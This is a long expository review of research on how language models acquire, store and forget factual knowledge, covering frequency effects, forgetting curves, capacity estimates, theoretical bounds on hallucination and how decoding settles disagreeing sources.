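*When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that, on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph did better than the much larger davinci-003 alone. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because a misleading paragraph led them to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The paper therefore proposes retrieving text only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold. This improved accuracy by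 up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3, so even a loose relationship between popularity and accuracy can be useful.

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern with nanochat. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the 1.9-billion-parameter models' accuracy on Natural Questions from about 23% to 48–49%, and accuracy then depended less on frequency. An irrelevant passage lowered one model's score from 22.6% to 19.4%. When the passage contained the answer, having the answer in the training data as well still seemed to help a little. The best model answered 77.9% of questions correctly when its corpus supported the answer and 73.7% when it did not, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

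### Do larger models learn the rare facts?

Kandpal and colleagues plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line suggested that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match people on these questions. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion as its example, which is a thousand times fewer.

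Neither figure is a good forecast. The BLOOM models span about a 300-fold range of sizes, but a quadrillion parameters is several thousand times the size of the largest, and a quintillion is several million times. Over that distance, a slight bend in the line would change the answer greatly. Both figures also depend on developers keeping the same corpus and training methods. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that more passes through the data, or a training objective that focuses on important facts, might help.

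On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for davinci-003. Accuracy rose with model size on questions about subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. But in the models that Christoph and colleagues trained, size consistently improved accuracy only on facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, where the gain was 2.4 to 3.7 points.

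These findings are consistent with each other if a larger model needs fewer repetitions to learn a fact. A larger model would then learn the facts that a small model just missed. Even the small models already knew most of the facts that appear most often in Wikipedia, so larger models had little room to improve on them. The least popular subjects in PopQA were probably too rare for any of the models tested. If this explanation is right, a still larger or better-trained model should learn facts about some of those subjects.

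Scores from 2022 are a poor guide to how accurate current models are. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs a more recent test called AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on specialised knowledge in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct. On the previous set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 57% in April 2026, and by September the best score was 67%.

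Size may account for some of these gains. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when the test launched, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its three trillion parameters might be one reason. The lower of the two BLOOM projections is still more than 300 times larger than that. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the test doesn't sort its questions by how often the answers appear in training text. A specialised question can have thousands of relevant documents, so nobody can tell from these scores whether accuracy still rises by about ten points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

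The test measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. That is roughly two thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

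How often a company's models guess can change much faster than how much they know. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was only four points higher.

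## Does repetition itself cause the learning?

Models are more accurate on frequent facts, but frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. Writers state a famous person's birthplace in many different wordings, whereas a minor painter's birthplace may appear only in one sentence that several websites have copied. Famous subjects are also more likely to appear in encyclopedias and newspapers, next to related facts that may make an answer easier to guess or store. Any of these confounders could make accuracy rise with frequency even if repetition itself had no effect.

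Researchers can adjust for confounders statistically, or they can change the training text and see what the model learns. But changing the text can introduce new confounders. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that deleting as many documents as Kandpal and colleagues did also changes how often other words appear and which subjects the corpus covers.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

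In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. The models were trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the team could count how often a subject and a possible answer share a sentence. They examined whether the models pick the answer that appears most often with the subject, regardless of which fact the sentence is about.

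They drew a diagram of their assumptions about what influences what, and used it to decide which variables to hold fixed. If X is the suspected cause, Y the model's answer and Z the confounders, the estimate is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where do(X) means setting X deliberately and not just observing it. In practice, this means comparing cases that have the same confounders, then averaging over all the groups. For example, the browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple, its most frequent companion, and 256 with Google, the runner-up. The counts are nearly equal, so comparing how often a model answers with each company helps to isolate the effect of being ranked first.

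The team also used sentences that changed the question, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that relies on co-occurrence will still complete this with "France".

Across 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, an answer was about 18 percentage points more likely because it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. This effect was 0.1 points in untrained models and would be 0.2 in a model that was always right. In the trained models, it was about 58 points for questions about capitals but 2 for questions about birthplaces. Having the exact sentence in the training text had a smaller average effect, about 4 points.

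Comparing two answers for the same subject controls for the subject's fame, an obvious confounder. But the estimates are correct only if the causal diagram includes every variable that affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues call this a strong, untestable assumption, and their diagram has no variable for the quality of the sources. The models they studied are also much older and smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

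### Editing the text and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided that assumption by editing the text that OLMo 2 models read early in pretraining. They looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and kept getting right afterwards. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. It lasted 500 steps (updates to the weights) for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each version five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

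Replacing the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, which were 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in that stretch of training, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts. However, accuracy remained 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer to that type of question. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer removed the learning completely, but that meant replacing 17% to 44% of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the edits had not simply made the model worse in general.

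Some learning may have remained after the smaller edit because the model had read about the facts earlier in training, or because it combined information from several documents. The search also looked for exact names, so a search for "Dante" would miss a passage that called him only "Alighieri". The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a fact without reading any statement of it.

For questions without a clear pair of names, the team found relevant documents by keyword search. The team then either removed these documents to suppress learning or moved them forward from the next stretch of training to speed it up. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

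| Model and question set | Learned questions, original text | After removing documents | Questions not yet learned, original text | After adding documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
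| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The questions not yet learned start below the 25% expected from guessing because the team chose questions the model had got wrong. Removing documents lowered accuracy in all six cases, and adding them raised it in all six. This is strong evidence that training on relevant text causes learning, but weaker evidence about repetition, since the experiment didn't vary how many times each fact appeared in training while holding everything else constant.

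How often a name appears in training text can also affect answers, separately from any claim about it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times France's area, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training text. The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small amount of text that compared countries correctly. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in their training text. They then chose by position in the question, and finally learned to compare the areas.

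When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for the more familiar name was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. With the usual uneven frequencies, the preference shrank during training but never disappeared. Choosing the more familiar name is a reasonable strategy, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. But the results show that mentions of France can make "France" a more likely answer to a question that those mentions don't answer.

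### What a single exposure does

Invented facts avoid most of the original confounders because their subjects have no fame and appear in no other documents. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. They resumed pretraining OLMo models and inserted the passages into the usual text, some once and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps. The repeated passages were either identical or reworded each time.

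After every step, the team measured the log probability the model assigned to the correct words in test sentences (higher means more likely). Some sentences copied the passage, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several statements from it.

The log probability rose soon after each exposure and then gradually fell, and the next exposure added to what remained. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for sentences that combined its statements. Because the researchers controlled when each passage appeared, these increases are the most direct evidence that repetition causes learning.

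The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter model, which supports the idea that larger models need fewer repetitions. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one trained on 170 billion, so longer pretraining doesn't seem to make a model learn facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining helps because it exposes the model to more facts, and to each fact more often.

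Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R is the fraction of the gain that remains, its change between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak is roughly

ΔR ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. For a 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, tested on paraphrased sentences, a was 0.25 when the passages were identical and 0.23 when the wording varied. Identical passages produced larger immediate gains, but the two versions ended up at a similar level by the end of the experiment.

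### Facts that recur too slowly

According to this formula, a model can read a fact any number of times without retaining it, if the exposures are too far apart. Suppose that a is 0.25, that the whole gain is still present one step after the peak, and that the logarithm is to base 10. (With natural logarithms, the gain would be gone after about 55 steps, yet Chang and colleagues still measured one about 1,100 steps after the last exposure.) The fraction of the gain left after t steps is then

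R = 1 − 0.25 · log₁₀ t

This gives 75% after 10 steps, 50% after 100, 25% after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000.

Suppose that each exposure adds the same gain and that each gain fades separately. The table shows how much the model retains just before the next exposure, after long training.

| Steps between exposures | Left from the latest exposure | Total left from all exposures, in single gains |
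|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0 |

If the fact appears every 20,000 steps, the model loses the whole gain long before the next exposure. It reads the fact 10 times in 200,000 steps and 100 times in two million, but it starts from nothing each time. If the fact appears every 100 steps, about a hundred past exposures still contribute something, but the total eventually levels off because older gains fade as new ones arrive. If forgetting works this way, learning depends on the rate at which the fact appears, and training for longer at the same rate eventually stops helping.

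Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of a fact the learnability threshold. They offer it as a hypothesis to explain why models do badly on rare facts. The figure is very uncertain because small differences in the decay constant *a* have large effects. Changing *a* from 0.25 to 0.23, the value for varied wording, raises the threshold in this example from 10,000 steps to about 22,000. The threshold probably also depends on how many related or conflicting facts the training data contains. A model whose training ends just after an exposure may retain a fact it would otherwise have lost.

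The threshold also depends on how the model is trained. When the team cut the text in each training step to a sixteenth, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the model forgot faster and the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, was dozens of times shorter. Two models trained on the same corpus could therefore retain different rare facts.

Gottesman and colleagues found signs of the same process with real facts. They saved 110 checkpoints during each pass through Wikipedia and knew which passages the model had read before each one. Models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. A model can forget only facts it has learned, and a frequent fact has more chances to be learned, lost and learned again. The pattern varied between types of relation. The kind of mention also mattered, as models learned facts better from passages that named the entities explicitly than from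 ones that used phrases such as "the team".

Results from Gottesman and colleagues' models also suggest that training on more text helps most with rare facts. On PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together, their models were 66% accurate, the same as the first OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, which had trained on far more text. The OLMo 2 model of that size reached 74%. Across all of PopQA, the scores were 7.4% for their models, 10.4% for the first OLMo model and 13.9% for the OLMo 2 model. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their models and the best ones to rare facts.

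### Before the first fact is learned

Repetition can also have almost no visible effect for a long time. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found this in *How do language models learn facts?*, where they trained small models, usually with about 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. The team then tested the models on new wordings of the biographies they had read.

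Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, for example which cities were common birthplaces, but nothing about individuals.
2. Its performance then stopped improving. On this plateau, it did about as well as an ideal model that knew the overall frequencies and nothing else.
3. It finally began to connect particular people with their own details, and its accuracy rose.

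The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people and the same number of biographies per step, each person appears half as often, so a plateau twice as long ends after the model has read roughly the same number of biographies of each person. This is consistent with the explanation that a model has to see someone several times before it can detect that the details belong to that person and aren't just typical values.

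During the plateau, the model also seems to develop a way of looking facts up. A language model's attention layers control how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. To predict a birthplace, these layers have to draw on the person's name, and until they do, training doesn't link the name to the city very effectively. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

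The lookup mechanism probably works for any name, so practice with a few frequent people should help a model learn about the others. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than the rest. But learning then slowed because the least frequent people appeared less often, and too much repetition of a small group led the model to memorise that group at the expense of the others. When there were many people or little training time, the model learned more overall from a moderately uneven mix than from an even one. Changing the mix during training worked better still.

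How well a model learns a rare fact therefore depends partly on how often other facts appear in its training text. This effect may matter less in ordinary pretraining, where the first general lookup mechanisms presumably form early, with trillions of training tokens still to come.

### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used similar biographies to measure how many bits of factual information a model can store. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and the details of one person come to about 47.6 bits. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people, then calculated from each model's loss how many bits it had stored.

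A model could store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. For example, information about 10 million people, including their names, amounts to about 516 million bits. Storing it would take about 258 million parameters at 2 bits each, or about 516 million at 1 bit. The model thus stores roughly as much from the first 100 exposures as from the next 900, which fits the finding that each additional document adds less than the one before.

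An exposure here means one occurrence of a fact in training, in any wording, rather than one pass through the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Common Crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. They estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. That estimate assumes sufficient exposure to every fact, which rare facts don't get.

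Repeating the same text was enough for a model to store facts, but not to make them usable. In one version of the experiment, the model read a single biography of each person 1,000 times and still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. However, earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a model trained this way can reproduce the text but can hardly ever use the facts in other tasks. When the wording varied, models could answer questions about the same facts after some further training. Varied wording took up no extra storage and may have saved some, because the model didn't have to memorise the exact sentences.

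This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can learn which words go together without learning the fact that connects them. They also found that the two kinds of knowledge are stored in different layers of the network. A model may therefore learn much less from a thousand copies of one press release than from a thousand independently written reports, although both add equally to a count that includes duplicates. The benefit of variety may appear only after many exposures, since Chang and colleagues saw little difference between copies and paraphrases after ten.

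How much a model learns from a given number of exposures also depends on the rest of the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text, which contained no useful knowledge. At 100 exposures, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful information as it had without the junk. More repetition narrowed the gap, but even at 1,000 exposures the model stored somewhat less than one that had read each fact only 100 times without junk.

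The researchers then put the same special token, similar to a website's name, at the start of every useful passage. The model was not told that the token marked useful text, but at 100 exposures the loss in stored knowledge shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. This tenfold increase in what the model stored required no extra repetition, so frequent facts may owe some of their advantage to appearing in recognisably informative sources.

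## Why are facts that appear only once so often wrong?

Models usually have to read a fact many times before they store it, which is one reason they do badly on facts that appear only once. But even a model that memorised every fact at first reading would still make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, for certain kinds of fact, such a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of the training text made up of facts that appear only once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

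In both proofs, the unavoidable errors are about facts that never appear in the training text. Facts that appear only once matter because counting them gives an estimate of how much is missing.

### Facts that no pattern predicts

The proofs apply to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from anything else it has read. Kalai and colleagues define an arbitrary fact as one whose correct value is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and doesn't depend on any other fact. Birthdays come close, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess another person's. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the year *The Shining* was published as an example of an arbitrary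 fact.

Systematic facts, by contrast, follow from rules. Perhaps nobody has ever written down that 17 is less than 252,395, but a model that has learned how to compare numbers can still get it right.

### Estimating how much is missing

Suppose someone has read N statements of birthdays and wants to know the chance that the next one will be about someone not yet mentioned. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of the N statements that are about people mentioned only once. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

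After a random shuffle, the last statement is new to the reader only if the person it describes appears nowhere else in the pile. The chance of this equals the single-occurrence share, and the next statement added to the pile should have almost the same chance of being new.

In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that a statement concerns person i. The chance that this person is missing from N independent statements is (1 − pᵢ)^N, so on average

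chance that the next statement is new = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

single-occurrence share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

These two averages differ by at most 1/N, however unevenly the text covers different people.

The estimate requires independent statements, but web pages often copy each other. If three websites republish every obituary in a newspaper, no birthday appears exactly once, so the estimate is that none are missing. If a developer then removes the copies, every birthday may appear once, and the estimate rises to 100%. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and so aren't independent.

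### What calibration means here

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a model generates. They group statements that the model produces with similar probability, and compare each group's total probability with how often its statements occur in real text. They count different wordings of the same fact as one fact.

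Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker version of calibration, which covers all the statements to which the model gives a probability above a single cut-off. The miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives these statements and the fraction they make up of new text from the same sources.

Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason that it favors frequency matching. If a and b differ, shifting some probability across the cut-off lowers the expected loss on new text. But a model trained for many passes over a small dataset can keep lowering its loss on that data while becoming overconfident.

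A model that only repeated sentences from its training text would make no false statements if that text was accurate, but it would be miscalibrated. If 20% of new statements concern facts absent from that text, the model gives a total probability of 100% to statements that make up only 80% of new ones.

Some evidence suggests that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were accurate before post-training and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which is hard to measure because a model can state the same fact in many ways.

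### The bound

Let s stand for the single-occurrence share, m for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N for the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A model's rate of false statements is at least the share of facts in its training data that appear only once, minus three corrections. The first correction is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, and the second is small when there is a lot of data. The third is the model's miscalibration, so when the first two are small, a model can have an error rate well below that share only by being less calibrated.

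The proof relates a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when classifying them as true or false. In the classification test, half the statements are true ones from the text and half are random false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If someone's birthday never appears in the text, the model does no better than a coin toss at separating the true date from false ones. When missing birthdays account for 20% of statements, the model misclassifies at least about 10%, so its error rate when writing is at least about 20%.

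Kalai and Vempala's original bound has the same structure, but the version that holds with 99% probability subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays, this is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points, which makes the bound almost useless. The bound works better for facts such as who ate what, where and why, because the false combinations far outnumber the true ones.

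### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Two hundred people appear once each, and another hundred appear eight times each. The single-occurrence share is 200/1,000, or 20%. (Two thirds of the 300 people appear only once, but the theorem uses the share of statements.)

About 20% of further birthday statements should therefore concern people the corpus doesn't cover. If a calibrated base model gives birthdays for people in the same proportions, it will have to guess about 20% of the time. One guess in 365 will be right by luck, so about 19.9% of its answers will be false.

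Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that behaves this way. It memorises every birthday it reads and gives random dates for everyone else, so in this case it makes no errors on the 200 people who appear once. Because the learner is perfectly calibrated, no one could prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general.

The 19.9% is an estimate, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. With 1,000 statements, the correction for sample size is about 240 percentage points, so the bound is far below zero. With the same 20% share and perfect calibration, the bound rises above zero at about 330,000 statements. It reaches 7.7% at a million and 18.0% at 100 million.

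The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- Users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. If they ask more about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.
- The model says "I don't know" only as often as the training text does.
- The text contains no false birthdays and writes every date in the same way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if either condition fails.

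More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection becomes. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model must state any falsehoods from how many it must state. The rate of falsehoods is roughly the probability of encountering a fact missing from the corpus, so a larger corpus helps only if it reduces that probability.

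### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more false statements when more of their training statements appear only once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Every training set contained 10,000 statements, but some sets repeated facts much more than others. Each model then generated 10,000 statements.

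As the single-occurrence share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the error rate to be lower than the single-occurrence share here because miscalibration also increased.

This fits the prediction, but the number of different facts changed too. A set of 10,000 statements contains 10,000 different facts if each fact appears once, but at most 5,000 if each appears at least twice. A bigram model makes errors by joining the beginning of one true statement to the end of another, and more facts give it more ways to do this. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase came from missing facts.

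Miao and Kearns also trained four existing language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on biographies of invented people. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8% across the training sets. Models trained on sets with lower shares made fewer false statements when they wrote biographies freely and recalled facts more accurately when prompted.

The team then deliberately made models less calibrated. They trained the smaller T5 model normally for two thirds of the run on a training set with a single-occurrence share of about 28%, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed at about its earlier level, whereas a model trained normally continued to improve slightly.

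Repeating examples late in training instead increased false statements from both GPT-2 models. Repeating them at the start reduced these models' false statements, but by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to most current chatbots than T5 is, so T5's 40% reduction is weak evidence about what would happen with chatbots.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model favour statements in which it has high confidence. The model then writes more about the people in the repeated examples and less about everyone else. This can lower the error rate in freely written text without adding any facts the model lacked, and it is unlikely to help a user who asks about a particular person. Miao and Kearns also warn that models may mention the repeated facts too often. They suggest repeating facts that appear only once instead of random examples, but didn't test this.

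### How far the argument reaches

Even an ideal learner would have at least the error rate given by the bound, and real models also get facts wrong that their training text contains. A model that sees a birthday once may never store it, or may forget it later. This is probably the more direct reason that models get single-occurrence facts wrong, and it adds to the errors the theorem predicts.

The theorem does not explain errors about facts that the text repeats. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong. Invented book and article titles are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala observe that most real publications appear in several places, and suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity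 to store all the real ones.

It also doesn't cover facts that a model can infer. Many facts are partly predictable, as when a name suggests a country, and a model can guess these correctly much more often than once in 365 tries. The error rate also depends on the number of possible answers. If the thousand statements had been answers to yes-or-no questions, random guesses about the missing ones would be right half the time, and the simple learner's error rate would be about 10% instead of 19.9%.

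The theorem also doesn't make errors inevitable for every model. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it isn't calibrated, because such admissions of ignorance are less common in ordinary text. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, which is why the 2026 article argues that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense.

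DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training when it invented three birthdays for Kalai. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to the way developers test models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing a random date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. In their 2026 experiment, four leading models answered each factual question twice and withheld the answer if the two answers differed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

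Finally, the proofs assume that everything in the training text is true, so they explain errors caused by scarce information but not falsehoods repeated on thousands of pages. Such a falsehood doesn't add to the count of facts that appear only once, and a model that states it may be perfectly calibrated.

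## When documents disagree, does the majority claim win?

Suppose the true answer to a question has a support share of 40%, meaning that 40% of the documents that answer the question give it and the other 60% give wrong answers. What a model outputs also depends on whether the wrong documents agree. If they are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, at 5% each, the true answer is easily the most likely output, but if they all give the same wrong answer, the model will favour that one.

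The table shows how often a model that matched these frequencies perfectly would answer correctly.

| How the other 60% divides | Sampling in proportion | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve wrong answers, 5% each | 40% | 84% | 100% |
| Two wrong answers, 30% each | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| One wrong answer, 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Under greedy decoding, a claim wins if it has more support than any single rival, even without a majority. If there are twelve equally common wrong answers, the correct answer wins when it appears in more than one thirteenth of the documents (about 7.7%).

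A model picks its answer one word at a time, so the probabilities of wrong answers can add up if those answers start with the same word. Suppose the true answer, Paris, has a probability of 40%, and twelve wrong answers, all places called Saint something, have 5% each. "Saint" then has a 60% probability as the first word, so greedy decoding picks it and has to continue with a false answer, even though Paris is the most likely single answer.

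Scattered errors can also make a model look more truthful than it is. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that many experiments compare the probability of the true answer with that of one false answer. Suppose half the documents are right and the rest are split evenly among ten false answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the true answer a probability of 50% and each false answer 5%. It passes every such comparison because the true answer is ten times as likely as any one false answer, yet half of its sampled answers are wrong.

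### Outperforming every source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used similar reasoning to explain how a model can outperform every person whose work it imitates. Suppose that k people each answer question x equally often, and that person i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). The ideal model's probability for that answer is the average

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

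A model that samples from this average gets the average of the people's scores, which can't be higher than the best person's. Lowering the temperature works like a vote, because it shifts probability towards the answer with the most combined support.

Suppose three people each know two of three facts, and each is wrong about a different one. Sampling gives the right answer 67% of the time, which is no better than any of the three people. Greedy decoding is right every time, because the majority answer to each question is correct. If all three are wrong about the same fact, greedy decoding also scores 67%.

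Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on records of Lichess games, each limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. For the model trained on the weakest players, 29.6% of moves matched a strong chess program's first choice at low temperature, compared with 22.6% under ordinary sampling. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players blunder in different ways and a majority vote over their moves removes the blunders.

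The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because these players' errors were less varied than those of weaker players, and they did find that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because they compared only three groups of players.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a network of facts from Wikidata, gave its people and places invented names, and simulated sources that each got only some of the facts right. To create an error, they replaced one of the two names in a fact with a random name of the same type. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by these sources. With 100 sources that each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. About 20 sources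 agreed on each true answer, while the errors of the other 80 were spread across different answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

People often share misconceptions, and a majority vote among them then gives the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if people write more about subjects they know. Suppose that 10 sources understand a subject and 90 share the same mistake about it. If each of the 90 writes about it a fifth as often as each of the 10, there are 18 mistaken documents for every 10 correct ones. If they write only a tenth as often, there are 9 for every 10, and the correct claim becomes the majority.

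In a second experiment, each simulated source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, mostly in particular areas. Accuracy rose as the sources kept more closely to their own areas, and was nearly perfect with enough sources. But the errors seem to have come from the same kind of random substitution as before, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when the sources all make the same mistake.

Copying has the opposite effect to expertise. If one website gets a date wrong, the error is isolated, but if sixty other sites republish it, the wrong date appears in sixty-one documents.

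### When a familiar word displaces the answer

Kang and Choi made an early test of whether a more frequent wrong answer displaces the right one. They counted documents in The Pile and tested four models trained on it, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They compared the models with a simple rule that always picks, from answers of a suitable type, the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. The rule got about 60% of the questions right, as did GPT-J when it had to choose from the same answers.

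In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, GPT-J output Tokyo (43 shared documents) instead of Kyoto (14) as the place where Yutaka Abe died, and Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744) as the owner of the research company Bell Labs. This share was 15% when the right answer appeared in more than half of the subject's documents and 95% when it appeared in about 1% of them.

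Some of that increase is inevitable, because a random wrong answer will often be more frequent than a right answer that is rare. But GPT-J's errors don't look random. Where the right answer appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents, the wrong word GPT-J gave appeared in 26% of them on average.

These are co-occurrence counts, so they don't show that the majority claim wins. Hardly any documents can have claimed that Google owned Bell Labs. The model probably answered "Google" because the word was familiar, even though a clear majority of the documents that named an owner named a different one.

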